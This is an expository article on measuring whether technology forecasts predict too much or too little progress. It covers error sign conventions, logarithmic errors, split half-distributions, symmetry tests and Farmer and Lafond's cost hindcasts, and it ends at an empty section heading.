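# Do forecasts of technological progress predict too little or too much?

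## What counts as predicting too little or too much progress?

Technology forecasting means estimating how cheap or capable a technology will be, or how soon it will be available. Energy planners use these estimates to decide which power stations to build, firms to time investments, and researchers to guess what their own field will look like in ten years. The best-known technology forecast is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. Costs in many other industries have also fallen roughly exponentially, though usually far more slowly (Farmer and Lafond, *How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015).

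Technological progress almost always exceeds forecasts or falls short of them. Anyone who wants to know which happens more often, or which error is worse, first has to decide what counts as each.

To be checked later, a forecast must name a quantity, a value and a date. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, criticizes television pundits and some managers for making forecasts with no date, which cannot be checked. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 2025 about costs in 2035 has a horizon of ten years. Errors usually grow with the horizon, because more unforeseen events can occur.

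### Which way is up

The forecast error is the gap between the outcome and the forecast. A forecast under-predicts progress if the technology comes sooner, costs less or works better than predicted, and over-predicts progress if it comes later, costs more or works worse. Three invented forecasts show why the direction of the error is easy to get wrong. They are forecasts of the cost of a battery per kilowatt-hour of storage, the score of the best AI system on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), and the year the first commercial fusion plant opens.

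| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cost | $100 | $80 | −$20 | Under-prediction |
| Battery cost | $100 | $125 | +$25 | Over-prediction |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 75% | +15 points | Under-prediction |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 45% | −15 points | Over-prediction |
| Opening year | 2040 | 2035 | −5 years | Under-prediction |
| Opening year | 2040 | 2046 | +6 years | Over-prediction |

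A forecast predicted too much progress if the actual cost was higher than forecast, the actual score was lower, or the actual date was later. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives a positive number for the cost and the date but a negative one for the score. Calling a forecast "too low" can also mislead. According to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, which means they predicted too much progress.

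A second source of confusion is that some published work subtracts the outcome from the forecast and some does the reverse. *Error measures* uses the forecast minus the outcome, because a forecast that is too high should have a positive error, and notes that statisticians commonly do the opposite. It advises making sure that everyone in a discussion uses the same definition. Farmer and Lafond subtract the forecast from the outcome, but their outcomes are costs, so a positive error means slower progress than predicted. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which scores predictions of completion counts for academic programmes, a positive error again means over-prediction, because the forecast is the numerator of the ratio.

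When a forecast is a date, "overpredicting" can mean predicting too little progress. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a hypothetical forecaster who overpredicts how long a product will last before it fails, meaning that he sets the date of failure too late. Overpredicting how long a new technology will take to arrive likewise means setting its arrival date too late.

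From here on, a positive error means more progress than predicted. For a benchmark score, the error is the outcome minus the forecast. For a cost or an arrival date, where a lower number means more progress, it is the forecast minus the outcome. Published results that use the opposite convention appear here with their signs reversed.

### Why costs go into logarithms

In the table, a battery forecast to cost $100 came in at $80 in one case and $125 in the other. Both forecasts were wrong by the same factor, since $100 is 1.25 times $80 and $125 is 1.25 times $100. Percentages make the second miss look worse, because $80 is 20% below the forecast and $125 is 25% above it.

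Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, trace such puzzles to the ordinary percentage, whose size depends on which of two numbers is the base. Halving a price is a change of −50% and doubling it is +100%, even though each undoes the other. Percentages also do not add up, since two successive rises of 5% make a total rise of 10.25%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two numbers avoids both problems. Halving gives −0.693, doubling gives +0.693, and successive changes add up. Tornqvist and colleagues show that this is the only measure of relative change that adds up and agrees with the ordinary percentage when changes are small.

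For costs, then, the error is

error = ln(forecast cost ÷ actual cost).

The error is +0.22 for the $80 battery and −0.22 for the $125 battery. It is +0.69 when the actual cost is half the forecast and −0.69 when it is double.

Percentage errors make under-predictions of progress look smaller than over-predictions by the same factor, because a cost can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any percentage. For example, Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar module capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330, or 99.96%. A rise by the same factor would be an increase of 232,900%. In natural logarithms, both changes have the same size, 7.75.

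Other quantities also have limits that restrict how far a forecast can miss in one direction. If the forecast for a benchmark score is 90%, a system can beat it by at most 10 points but can fall 90 points short. A technology that someone in 2030 expects in 2040 can arrive at most ten years early but any number of years late. For dates, it helps to compare logarithms of the waiting time, since waits of five and twenty years are then equally far from a predicted ten. No adjustment this simple removes the ceiling on a test score, and a run of small under-predictions near the top of a benchmark may reflect the ceiling more than the forecasters' skill.

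### Single numbers and spreads of probability

The forecasts in the table are all point forecasts, which means each gives one number. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes and how likely they are. Such forecasts might give an 80% chance that the battery's cost lies between $70 and $140, a 10% chance that the benchmark score passes 80%, and even odds that the fusion plant opens by 2040. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains that probabilistic forecasts are preferred because a hospital planning its beds, or a grid operator balancing supply and demand, needs to know how far the outcome could be from the central estimate. The paper says these forecasts should be calibrated, so that outcomes given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and sharp, which means narrow enough to be informative.

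Farmer and Lafond call point forecasts dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. Using data up to 2013, they forecast that the price of solar modules would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

A point forecast misses whenever the outcome differs from it. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals miss one outcome in five on average, so a single outcome outside an interval is very weak evidence that a forecaster tends to predict too little or too much progress. Detecting such a tendency requires collecting many intervals and counting how many outcomes fall beyond each end.

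Point forecasts hide a further ambiguity. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for one number makes sense only if the forecaster knows how it will be scored, or which summary of the possible outcomes to give, such as the mean or the median. The two can differ noticeably. In an artificial example from Taggart and colleagues, the time until a product fails has a mean of 6.00 months and a median of 5.67, because a few products last very long. Treat the failure as the arrival of a technology. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities perfectly and published the mean would see the technology arrive early about 55% of the time. The late arrivals would miss by about a quarter more on average, and the errors would cancel out. That forecaster has made no mistake, and still the record is lopsided. (Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost, which avoids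 this particular trap.)

If a forecast says a fusion plant will open by 2040 and none has opened by then, the forecast has over-predicted progress, but nobody can yet tell by how much. Statisticians call this censoring. Taggart and colleagues encounter this problem in flood forecasts that run seven days ahead. If a river has not crossed the danger level by the end of the seventh day, they know only that the waiting time is longer than seven days. They show that with such a cut-off, a forecast of the median waiting time can still be scored soundly, but a forecast of the mean cannot.

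### Three meanings of "skewed"

Forecasts can err by predicting too little progress or too much. People who call a record of forecasts skewed may mean that one of these errors is more frequent, is typically larger, or has the more extreme cases. The same record can be skewed toward too little progress in one of these senses and toward too much in another.

In a hypothetical set of ten cost forecasts, six over-predicted progress, with log errors of −0.2, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.4, and four under-predicted it, with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. The over-predictions are more frequent and typically larger, with a median size of 0.3 against 0.15. But the largest error by far is an under-prediction, where the cost came in at about a seventh of what the forecaster expected. That error raises the average of all ten to +0.06, so a reader who saw only the average would think the forecasts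 were very slightly too cautious, even though most were too optimistic.

Comparing the typical sizes of overpredictions and underpredictions therefore requires sorting the errors by sign first, as *Predicting Company Growth using Scaling Theory informed Machine Learning* (2024) does for forecasts of firms' accounts. The largest errors need separate attention because the usual summary measures give them very different weights. *Error measures* gives an example with ten forecasts of 11 and outcomes that alternate between 10 and 12. Changing one outcome from 10 to 20 raises the average absolute error from 1 to 1.8 and the average squared error from 1 to 9.

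Bias, by contrast, means that the typical error is not zero, so the whole set of errors is shifted to one side. In another example from the same chapter, every forecast is exactly half a unit too low. These forecasts are biased, but their errors are not lopsided because they are all identical. Skewness, in the statistician's sense, is lopsidedness of the errors around their own centre, wherever that centre lies, and a record can have it without any bias.

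### Forecasts that nobody made at the time

Some of the evidence on forecast errors comes from published predictions that others later checked. Much of the rest comes from hindcasts, which are forecasts computed today using only the data available at some past date and then compared with what happened next.

Farmer and Lafond tested a simple forecasting rule on 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. Starting from a past year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of a technology's cost and extended that rate into the future. They repeated this from different starting years, with horizons of up to 20 years, which produced 6,391 forecasts whose outcomes were already known. No collection of published forecasts is as uniform, and a mechanical rule removes the influence of forecasters' concern for their reputations. The number of forecasts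 somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, though, because many cover the same stretch of history and are far from independent.

The choice of cases can also reintroduce hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their full cost records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster working before those records were complete could not have known which ones to drop.

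Unlike hindcasts, published forecasts show what people actually expected, and they can draw on knowledge that no cost series contains, such as a new factory about to open. But Farmer and Lafond warn that experts rely on the same information, follow one another, and sometimes have a stake in the answer. When hindcasts err mostly in one direction, the imbalance reflects how technologies depart from a fixed rule and which technologies were tested. In published forecasts, the forecasters' habits and interests also contribute to any such imbalance.

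Suppose a record of forecasts is lopsided, with a long tail of very large under-predictions. The tail may exist because technologies occasionally leap far ahead of their earlier trend, in which case there is a continuing risk of sudden progress. But it could also result from how people made the predictions, chose which ones to check, and scored them.

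## How are errors split into two half-distributions, and what do the halves show?

Splitting forecast errors into two half-distributions shows differences between under-predictions and over-predictions that an average can hide. The analyst puts all the errors on a common scale, separates the two groups, drops the signs, and plots a curve for each group of how often errors of each size occur. Farmer and Lafond plotted such curves for their hindcasts.

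### Putting the errors on a common scale

Costs are far more erratic for some technologies than for others. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost has a standard deviation (a measure of typical fluctuation) of 0.24 for transistors and 0.02 for neoprene rubber. A ten-year forecast that misses the log cost by 0.3, or a factor of 1.35, is unremarkable for transistors but very surprising for neoprene rubber. If an analyst pooled the raw errors, the largest would come mostly from the most erratic technologies and the longest forecast horizons.

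Farmer and Lafond derive an adjustment from a simple model, a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Their forecasting rule extends the average of the last m yearly changes h years ahead. The shocks of those h years accumulate, which adds hK² to the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation). The average is also slightly off, because it comes from only m noisy changes, and extending it over h years multiplies the mistake by h. That adds h²K²/m. Altogether,

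variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m).

Dividing each error by K√(h + h²/m) therefore puts every technology and horizon on the same scale. With five past changes (m = 5), the square root is 1.1 at a horizon of one year, 5.5 at ten years and 10 at twenty. The ten-year miss of 0.3 becomes 0.2 units for transistors and 2.7 units for neoprene rubber.

The formula assumes that shocks in successive years are independent. If part of each shock carries over into the next year, errors are usually larger. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which applies the same approach to forecasts based on cumulative production, gives an approximation for long horizons and long records in which the variance grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the fraction that carries over. If half of each shock carries over, the variance is 1.8 times as large. An error in this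 factor stretches or shrinks both halves of the distribution alike, so it has little effect on a comparison between them.

Nobody knows the true K, so Farmer and Lafond estimate it from the same five changes as the trend. When those five years are calm, the estimate is too small and the scaled error too large. As a result, even normally distributed shocks produce scaled errors that follow Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. With five changes, errors beyond four units occur on each side about 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.003% under a normal curve. A heavy tail on one side is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the other side.

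Published forecasts don't include a K. An analyst can use the quantity's past volatility, or divide the error by the forecaster's stated range, as Shlyakhter and colleagues did for energy projections in the 1990s.

### Two curves and two denominators

For each size x, the analyst counts the under-predictions larger than x and the over-predictions larger than x, then converts the counts into shares. The table shows the results for the ten invented forecasts, whose errors are assumed to be on a common scale already. Four were under-predictions, by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and six were over-predictions, by between 0.2 and 0.4.

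| Size x | Under-predictions beyond x, share of all errors | Over-predictions beyond x, share of all errors | Under-predictions beyond x, share of their own side | Over-predictions beyond x, share of their own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Farmer and Lafond divide by the number of all errors. Each curve then starts at the frequency of its side, here 40% and 60%, and its height anywhere gives the chance that a forecast drawn from the record missed by that much in that direction. Dividing by the number of errors on the same side makes both curves start at 100% and removes frequency from the picture. What remains is the shape, meaning how the sizes spread out once a forecast has missed in that direction. The two versions are related by

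share of all errors = frequency of the side × share of that side.

Each half-distribution covers only the errors on its side, so reading its probabilities as chances across all forecasts can make a rare danger look common. If 5% of a record's errors are under-predictions and a fifth of those exceed three units, the under-prediction curve shows a 20% chance of exceeding three units, but the chance across all forecasts is 1%.

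The vertical axis is logarithmic, so the steps from 10% to 1% and from 1% to 0.1% have equal heights. On an ordinary axis, the extreme errors would be hard to see because everything below about 1% would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, changing the denominator moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If the sizes of the errors follow an exponential distribution, the curve is a straight line. A normal distribution gives a curve that bends down more and more steeply, while a heavy tail gives one that flattens out. The far end of the curve is based on very few forecasts. In a record of 1,000 errors, the point at 0.1% represents a single error.

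### Fitting a curve to each half

A fitted curve summarizes each side in one or two numbers. The simplest choice is the half-normal distribution, which describes the size of a normally distributed error without its sign. For an error of size x and a scale s, its density is

g(x; s) = √(2/π) × (1/s) × exp(−x²/2s²).

Half of such errors are smaller than 0.67s and about 5% exceed 2s. The best estimate of s is the root mean square of the errors on that side, which is the square root of their average squared value. If p is the share of under-predictions, a is their scale and b is the scale of the over-predictions, the whole record has density p × g(x; a) on the under-prediction side and (1 − p) × g(x; b) on the other. The share p can take any value from 0 to 1, regardless of a and b.

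For the ten forecasts, p is 0.4, a is 1.0 and b is 0.31. The under-prediction scale, a, is about three times the over-prediction scale, b, entirely because of one error of 2.0. A half-normal distribution with a scale of 1.0 implies that half of the under-predictions exceed about 0.7, but only one of the four does.

This sensitivity to extremes can make prediction intervals less accurate. Svetunkov and Kourentzes (2016), in *Asymmetric prediction intervals using half moment of distribution*, tested separate left and right standard deviations on the sales of 12 heavily promoted products. Compared with a single standard deviation, the lower limits of their prediction intervals were closer to the observed quantiles (an average distance of 1.11 instead of 1.93), but the upper limits were further away (2.66 instead of 1.93). They propose adding up the square roots of the error sizes instead of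 the squares. An error of 2.0 then counts 4.5 times as much as an error of 0.1, instead of 400 times as much. With the split at the median, this reduced the total distance for both limits from 3.85 to 2.87.

Another remedy is a half-Student t, whose density is proportional to

(1 + x²/νs²)^(−(ν+1)/2).

The extra number ν, the degrees of freedom, determines how quickly the tail shrinks. Far from the centre, doubling x divides the share of errors larger than x by about 2^ν. This factor is 16 when ν is 4, but only 2 when ν is 1 (the Cauchy distribution). As ν grows, the curve approaches the half-normal.

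Physical and medical measurements give some reason to allow for heavy tails in forecast errors. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the differences between measurements of the same quantity by their reported uncertainties. The results fitted Student t distributions, often almost Cauchy, and disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as under a normal distribution. Measuring a constant is presumably easier than forecasting a technology, so we should not assume by default that errors have normal tails relative to forecasters' stated uncertainties.

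The two sides can have different scales, different tails or both. Rubio and Steel (2014) work out the general case in *Bayesian modelling of skewness and kurtosis with two-piece scale and shape distributions*. They call a difference in scale "main-body skewness" and a difference in tail shape "tail skewness". How often errors fall on each side shows very little about tail skewness. If both sides have the same scale and meet at the same height in the middle, with ν equal to 1 for under-predictions and 10 for over-predictions, then by Rubio and Steel's formulas only 55% of errors are under-predictions. Yet under-predictions of more than ten scale units make up 3.5% of all errors, while over-predictions that large make up less than one in a million. Averages are also useless when ν is 1 or less on either side, because the error distribution then has no mean and the average of the recorded errors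 never settles down as the record grows.

### The two-piece normal

Free weights usually leave a jump in the density at zero, because the two halves have different heights there. The two-piece normal distribution removes the jump. It joins half of a normal curve with scale a to half of one with scale b at their common peak, the mode, and rescales them so that they meet. The peak of each half is proportional to its weight divided by its scale. Setting p/a equal to (1 − p)/b gives

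share of under-predictions = a/(a + b),

provided that the mode is at zero. The wider side always holds more of the errors.

*The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution* (Wallis, 2014) traces this curve to Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, whose book on it appeared in 1897, ten years after his death. Fechner wanted a law of deviations that did not assume symmetry. In his data, the average deviations above and below the mode had the same ratio as the numbers of observations above and below it, which is equivalent to the formula above. Francis Galton had tried joining two half-normals without rescaling them, which left a break in the middle of the curve. He called this method "extremely rude and scarcely defensible". Karl Pearson attacked Fechner's version in 1905 and wrongly denied that Fechner had invented it. Wallis describes several later rediscoveries in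 physics, statistics and meteorology. The curve became widely known in the late 1990s, when the Bank of England and the Swedish central bank used it to publish inflation forecasts with unequal risks on the two sides.

Suppose the under-prediction scale a is 2 and the over-prediction scale b is 1. Two thirds of outcomes then exceed a forecast placed at the mode. By Wallis's formulas, the median is 0.64 above the mode and the mean is 0.80 above it, so half of outcomes exceed a forecast of the median and only 46% exceed a forecast of the mean. The difference in scale matters much more in the tails. With the forecast at the mode, 21% of outcomes are under-predicted by more than 2 units and 1.5% are over-predicted by that much. For errors of more than 4 units, the shares are 3% and 0.002%.

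Pearson complained that the two-piece normal curve "fails us hopelessly", partly because its tails can only be slightly heavier than a normal curve's. The curve also ties the share of errors on each side to their size, which is at least as restrictive for forecast errors. With its mode at zero, it cannot describe a record of many small over-predictions and a few large under-predictions, though such a record is possible. The two-piece normal requires p/(1 − p) to equal a/b. In the ten invented forecasts these are 0.67 and about 3.2, so the free-weight model describes them better, despite its jump at zero.

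### A shift that looks like skewness

The two halves can differ even when the errors are symmetric. For example, if a forecaster is slightly too cautious about everything, the errors might follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.5. Splitting them at zero gives the following shares.

| | Under-predictions | Over-predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 69% | 31% |
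| Beyond 2 standard deviations, share of all errors | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Beyond 2 standard deviations, share of own side | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| Scale of the fitted half-normal | 1.23 | 0.82 |

On this evidence, under-predictions are more frequent, typically larger and about eleven times as likely to be extreme. But adding 0.5 to every forecast would remove the whole asymmetry. The errors are not skewed and no single outcome was unusual, so the asymmetry is not evidence that technologies sometimes leap ahead and rarely stall. Dividing by the number of errors on each side does not remove the asymmetry, since the share beyond two standard deviations is still nearly five times as high for under-predictions.

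The apparent asymmetry also grows with the size of the errors. For a normal curve with standard deviation s, shifted by d, the density at +x is exp(2dx/s²) times the density at −x. In the example, this ratio is 2.7 at one standard deviation, 7.4 at two and 20 at three. A small bias therefore changes this ratio most in the tails, where people look for signs of sudden progress.

Splitting the errors at their median removes the apparent asymmetry caused by the shift. The analyst subtracts the median error, here 0.5, from every error and separates the results by sign. Each side then holds half of the errors, and on each side 2.3% of all errors lie more than two standard deviations from the median. The two-piece normal in the previous example still has different halves after the same subtraction, because its asymmetry does not come from a shift.

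The mean is a worse splitting point than the median because a long tail pulls it in that direction. The mode makes sense in theory but is hard to estimate, as Fechner warned. Svetunkov and Kourentzes ran simulations with normal data, where the true mean, median and mode coincide. Intervals based on the estimated mode were about six times as far from the correct limits as those based on the median.

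In the ten invented forecasts, the over-predictions are typically larger when errors are measured from zero, but the upward surprises are larger throughout when errors are measured from the median. The median error is −0.2, so the typical forecast was somewhat too optimistic. The four largest errors above the median are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.2 away from it, while no error below it is more than 0.2 away.

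The median split cannot replace the zero split, because anyone who relied on the forecasts suffered the errors measured from zero. Splitting at the median discards the bias and how often forecasts were too low or too high, so both need reporting separately. A single median for all the forecasts may also not be enough. If forecasters are unbiased about most technologies but far too cautious about a few, the pooled errors have a long tail even though the errors for each technology are symmetric. Subtracting a separate median for each technology or horizon would show this, if each group has enough forecasts.

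### Testing the difference

A sign test checks whether under-predictions and over-predictions are equally frequent. If they are, the number of under-predictions among independent forecasts behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A split of six to four or wider would then occur 75% of the time among ten forecasts, so the invented record gives no evidence of a preferred direction. Among 100 forecasts, a split of 69 to 31 or wider would occur about 0.02% of the time. The sign test detects bias, but it can't distinguish a shift from skew, because the shifted normal errors would fail it as badly as skewed ones. The signed-rank test, which also uses the order of the errors by size, has the same limitation when the analyst applies it around zero.

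Testing for skewness means comparing errors around their own centre. *Mixtures of equispaced normal distributions and their use for testing symmetry* (2012) states the condition for symmetry about a centre c as F(c − x) = 1 − F(c + x) for every x, where F(y) is the share of errors below y. This means that as many errors must lie more than x below the centre as more than x above it. An equivalent check compares the distance from the median up to the 90th percentile with the distance down to the 10th. For the shifted normal, both distances are 1.28. For the two-piece normal with one scale twice the other, they are 2.24 and 1.67, a ratio of 1.3, and the ratio for the 99th and 1st percentiles is 1.5. Comparing several pairs of percentiles shows whether an asymmetry lies in the main body of errors or only in the tail.

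The traditional test instead averages the cubes of the deviations from the mean. *A class of optimal tests for symmetry based on local Edgeworth approximations* (2011) proves that this test is optimal when the errors are close to normal. But cubing gives a single extreme error enormous weight, and for a Student t distribution with three or fewer degrees of freedom the expected cube does not exist. The triples test avoids this problem by taking every set of three errors and counting how often the middle one lies closer to the lowest than to the highest.

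An analyst can also fit a two-piece normal twice, once with equal scales and once with scales that can differ, and compare how well the two versions fit the data. Wallis credits this test to Kimber (1985). Both versions estimate the mode, so a shift in all the errors isn't mistaken for asymmetry. Subtracting an estimated median before running a test is riskier. A sign test would then show an even split by construction, and a signed-rank test would need recalibrating, for example with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples from the data.

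Errors in a probabilistic forecast can be measured against its own percentiles. If a forecaster gives 10th and 90th percentiles for progress, outcomes should land above the 90th about 10% of the time and below the 10th equally often. (For a cost or an arrival date, the 90th percentile of progress is the 10th percentile of the forecast number.) The two counts have to stay separate because their total can hide a bias. With 100 independent forecasts, 18 outcomes above the range and 2 below it give exactly the promised 80% coverage, yet each count is almost three standard deviations from the expected 10.

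These counts alone are not enough to distinguish a shift from skewness. If the forecasts are normal curves with the right width but centred half a standard deviation too low, 22% of outcomes land above the 90th percentile and 4% below the 10th. With that shift, 69% of outcomes also exceed the forecaster's median. If only half do, the centre was right and the ranges were too short on one side.

Counting exceedances also ignores their size, so an outcome just beyond the 90th percentile counts the same as one ten times further away. In *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts*, Taylor (2021) proposes replacing percentiles with expectiles. An expectile is the point where the average overshoot and the average shortfall are in a chosen ratio, so every error affects it. Taylor compares a percentile interval and an expectile interval that both run from −2.33 to 2.33 for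 a normal distribution. For a skewed distribution with the same mean and variance, the percentile interval runs from −1.99 to 3.16 and the expectile interval from −2.42 to 4.36. Expectiles are more sensitive to the long tail, but few forecasters outside statistics would know how to state an expectile.

Taylor also shows that a forecaster can get the counts right without any skill. The forecaster states a range far above anything possible in a random tenth of cases, a range far below anything possible in another tenth, and a range too wide to miss in the rest. One outcome in ten then lands beyond each end, as it should. Taylor's test detects this by checking whether the misses depend on the stated limits.

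### Thousands of errors, few independent ones

All these probabilities assume that the errors are independent. But ten-year forecasts made in 2000 and 2001 share nine of the ten years in which shocks accumulate, so their errors are nearly the same. Farmer and Lafond's procedure yields 23 ten-year forecasts from the 38-year transistor series, but the series has room for only three that do not overlap.

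Long series also get more weight. By their formula for the number of possible forecasts, American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, or a fifth of the total, though it is only one of 53 technologies. They report that weighting every technology equally does not change their results qualitatively.

A single exceptional year can therefore account for a whole tail of the distribution. If a technology's yearly fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.05, and its log cost falls one year by 0.5 more than usual, every ten-year forecast made in the ten years before the drop under-predicts progress by about 0.5. The five forecasts made just after the drop include it in the trend they extend, so they over-predict progress by about 1.0. Putting these fifteen errors on the common scale reverses their order, because the drop inflates the estimate of K for the five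 later forecasts. The under-predictions become about 1.8 units and the over-predictions about 0.8. In a chart of scaled errors, the drop would appear as a cluster of large under-predictions, and the over-predictions that followed would look ordinary, even though they were larger before scaling.

Different technologies also share shocks. A recession or a change in the oil price affects many costs in the same year, and experts who read the same reports make similar mistakes. Even weak dependence of this kind is expensive. If every pair among n errors has correlation r, their average is only as precise as that of

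n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With 100 errors and a correlation of 0.1, this is about nine, and no number of additional forecasts can raise it above ten. Signs are less correlated than sizes (0.064 in this case, if the errors are normal), which leaves the equivalent of 14 independent signs. A split of 69 to 31 is then 1.4 standard errors from even instead of 3.8, and could easily be chance.

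Dropping near-duplicates removes some of the dependence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* leaves out extra series on solar modules and some very long series for this reason. Farmer and Lafond deal with the overlap by simulating copies of their dataset. For each technology, they generate an artificial cost history with the same length, average rate of decline and volatility as the real one, but with symmetric random shocks. They then apply their forecasting rule as they did to the real histories, which produces the same number of forecasts with the same overlaps. They repeat this up to 10,000 times. The copies show how far the errors stray from the theoretical curve by chance alone.

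The same method works for any measure of asymmetry. An analyst could compute the gap between the shares of under-predictions and over-predictions beyond two units in each simulated copy, then count how many copies have a gap as large as the real one. If 20% of them do, the asymmetry is weak evidence, however many forecasts there are. Simulating each technology separately reproduces the overlap but leaves out the shocks that technologies share. To include them, the simulation would have to draw the shocks for all technologies in a given year together.

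Published forecasts don't follow a rule that can be rerun on artificial data. A rougher method is to group forecasts that share a target or a period, then randomly flip the signs of the errors many times, always flipping all the errors in a group together. If the real imbalance is no larger than most of the imbalances this produces, chance could explain it. With eight groups there are only 256 ways to flip the signs, so even if every group errs in the same direction, the probability of an imbalance that large arising by chance is 2 in 256, or 0.8%.

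## When past cost trends are extrapolated, on which side do the errors fall?

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the recent cost trends of 53 technologies and found no clear tendency to predict too much or too little progress at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, the forecasts tended to predict too much, with costs falling somewhat less than expected. However, few technologies contribute to that result, and the choice of the 53 depended on how their costs had turned out.

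These forecasts are based on a generalized form of Moore's law, in which the cost of each technology changes by a roughly constant percentage a year. That percentage varies widely between technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's American data, the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a long-term trend, while the price of nuclear electricity has doubled or tripled. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

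### Starting from the line or from the latest cost

The way a forecaster extends a trend affects which side the errors fall on. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a straight line to all of a technology's past log costs and used that line as the forecast. This treats any departure from the line as temporary. In their solar data, which ended in 2009, costs had recently risen above the line, so the forecast for the next year dropped sharply back to it. If such a departure lasts, the forecast predicts too much progress when the latest cost is above the line and too little when it is below.

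Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead, because in their random-walk model a shock shifts the cost permanently. They report that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

The error at a horizon of h years has two parts:

error = h × (estimated yearly change − true yearly change) − sum of the h later shocks.

Changes are measured in log cost, so they are negative when costs fall. Suppose the true change is −0.10 a year, but five lucky years make it look like −0.13. Over ten years, the misjudged trend adds −0.3 to the forecast error, so the forecast predicts too much progress. If later shocks lower the log cost by a further 0.1, the error is −0.2, and the technology costs 22% more than forecast.

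If the trend is constant and the shocks are symmetric, extrapolated costs are as likely to be too high as too low. A lasting imbalance would suggest that trends tend to change in one direction or that the shocks are asymmetric.

The error from misjudging the trend grows faster with the forecast horizon than the error from shocks. In the variance factor h + h²/m, where h is the horizon and m is the length of the history, the shocks contribute h and the misjudged trend contributes h²/m. With five years of history, the two are equal at a horizon of five years. At twenty years, the misjudged trend accounts for 80% of the variance, so long-range errors mostly depend on how well those five years represent the next twenty.

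| Horizon | Hindcasts | Technologies | Hindcasts about milk | Variance from the misjudged trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 684 | 53 | 11% | 17% |
| 5 years | 477 | 48 | 14% | 50% |
| 11 years | 252 | 24 | 25% | 69% |
| 20 years | 121 | 9 | 45% | 80% |

The counts follow from the lengths of the 53 cost records, which Farmer and Lafond list. The counts for all twenty horizons add up to the full 6,391 hindcasts.

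### Balanced for eleven years, then a lean

Farmer and Lafond found that, overall, the scaled errors were a good fit to the Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom that their model predicts. For horizons up to 11 years, they could not reject the hypothesis of no bias, even at the lenient 10% level. At longer horizons, they found evidence that costs came in higher than forecast (a positive error in their paper, but a negative one here). They describe the shortfall in progress as slight and caution that there is much less data at these horizons.

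A weak test can also miss a bias. There are 252 hindcasts at 11 years, but the 24 records contain only 36 non-overlapping periods of that length. If a technology's yearly changes in log cost have a standard deviation of 0.07, which is common for the chemicals in this dataset, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.42 for its 11-year errors. The average of 36 independent errors of that size has a standard error of 0.07, so the test would often miss a bias of less than about 0.14, or 15% of the cost. The result is evidence against a large general bias in either direction over a decade, but it does not rule out a modest one.

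Even less evidence supports the lean at longer horizons. At twenty years only nine technologies remain, and their data contain only 11 non-overlapping periods of that length. Milk, primary aluminium and primary magnesium supply 84 of the 121 hindcasts. If the costs of two or three such products stopped falling as fast as before, the pooled errors would lean towards over-predicting progress, whatever happened to technologies in general. Giving each technology equal weight would reduce the influence of milk, but the sample would still contain only nine technologies.

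One plausible reason a long extrapolation might over-predict progress is that part of a product's cost may not fall. Farmer and Lafond discuss coal-fired electricity, where fuel makes up about 40% of the cost and has no downward trend. However cheap the plant becomes, the electricity can't cost less than the fuel. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $40 never changes and $60 falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The total at first falls by about 6% a year. At that rate it would reach about $30 in twenty years, but it reaches only $48, because the part that doesn't improve makes up a growing share of the total. Farmer and Lafond do not offer this as an explanation for the lean in their errors, and nine technologies are too few to confirm it.

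Their tests with longer histories give some reason to doubt a strong general slowdown. When they used up to 16 past changes instead of 4, the errors shrank roughly as they should if the trends were stable. With 16 past changes, the variance factor at twenty years is 45 instead of 100. If trends routinely changed slope, the older data would have been a poor guide and much of this gain would have disappeared. But this test uses squared errors, so it can't rule out a moderate bias in one direction.

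### Why the errors were larger than the simple model predicts

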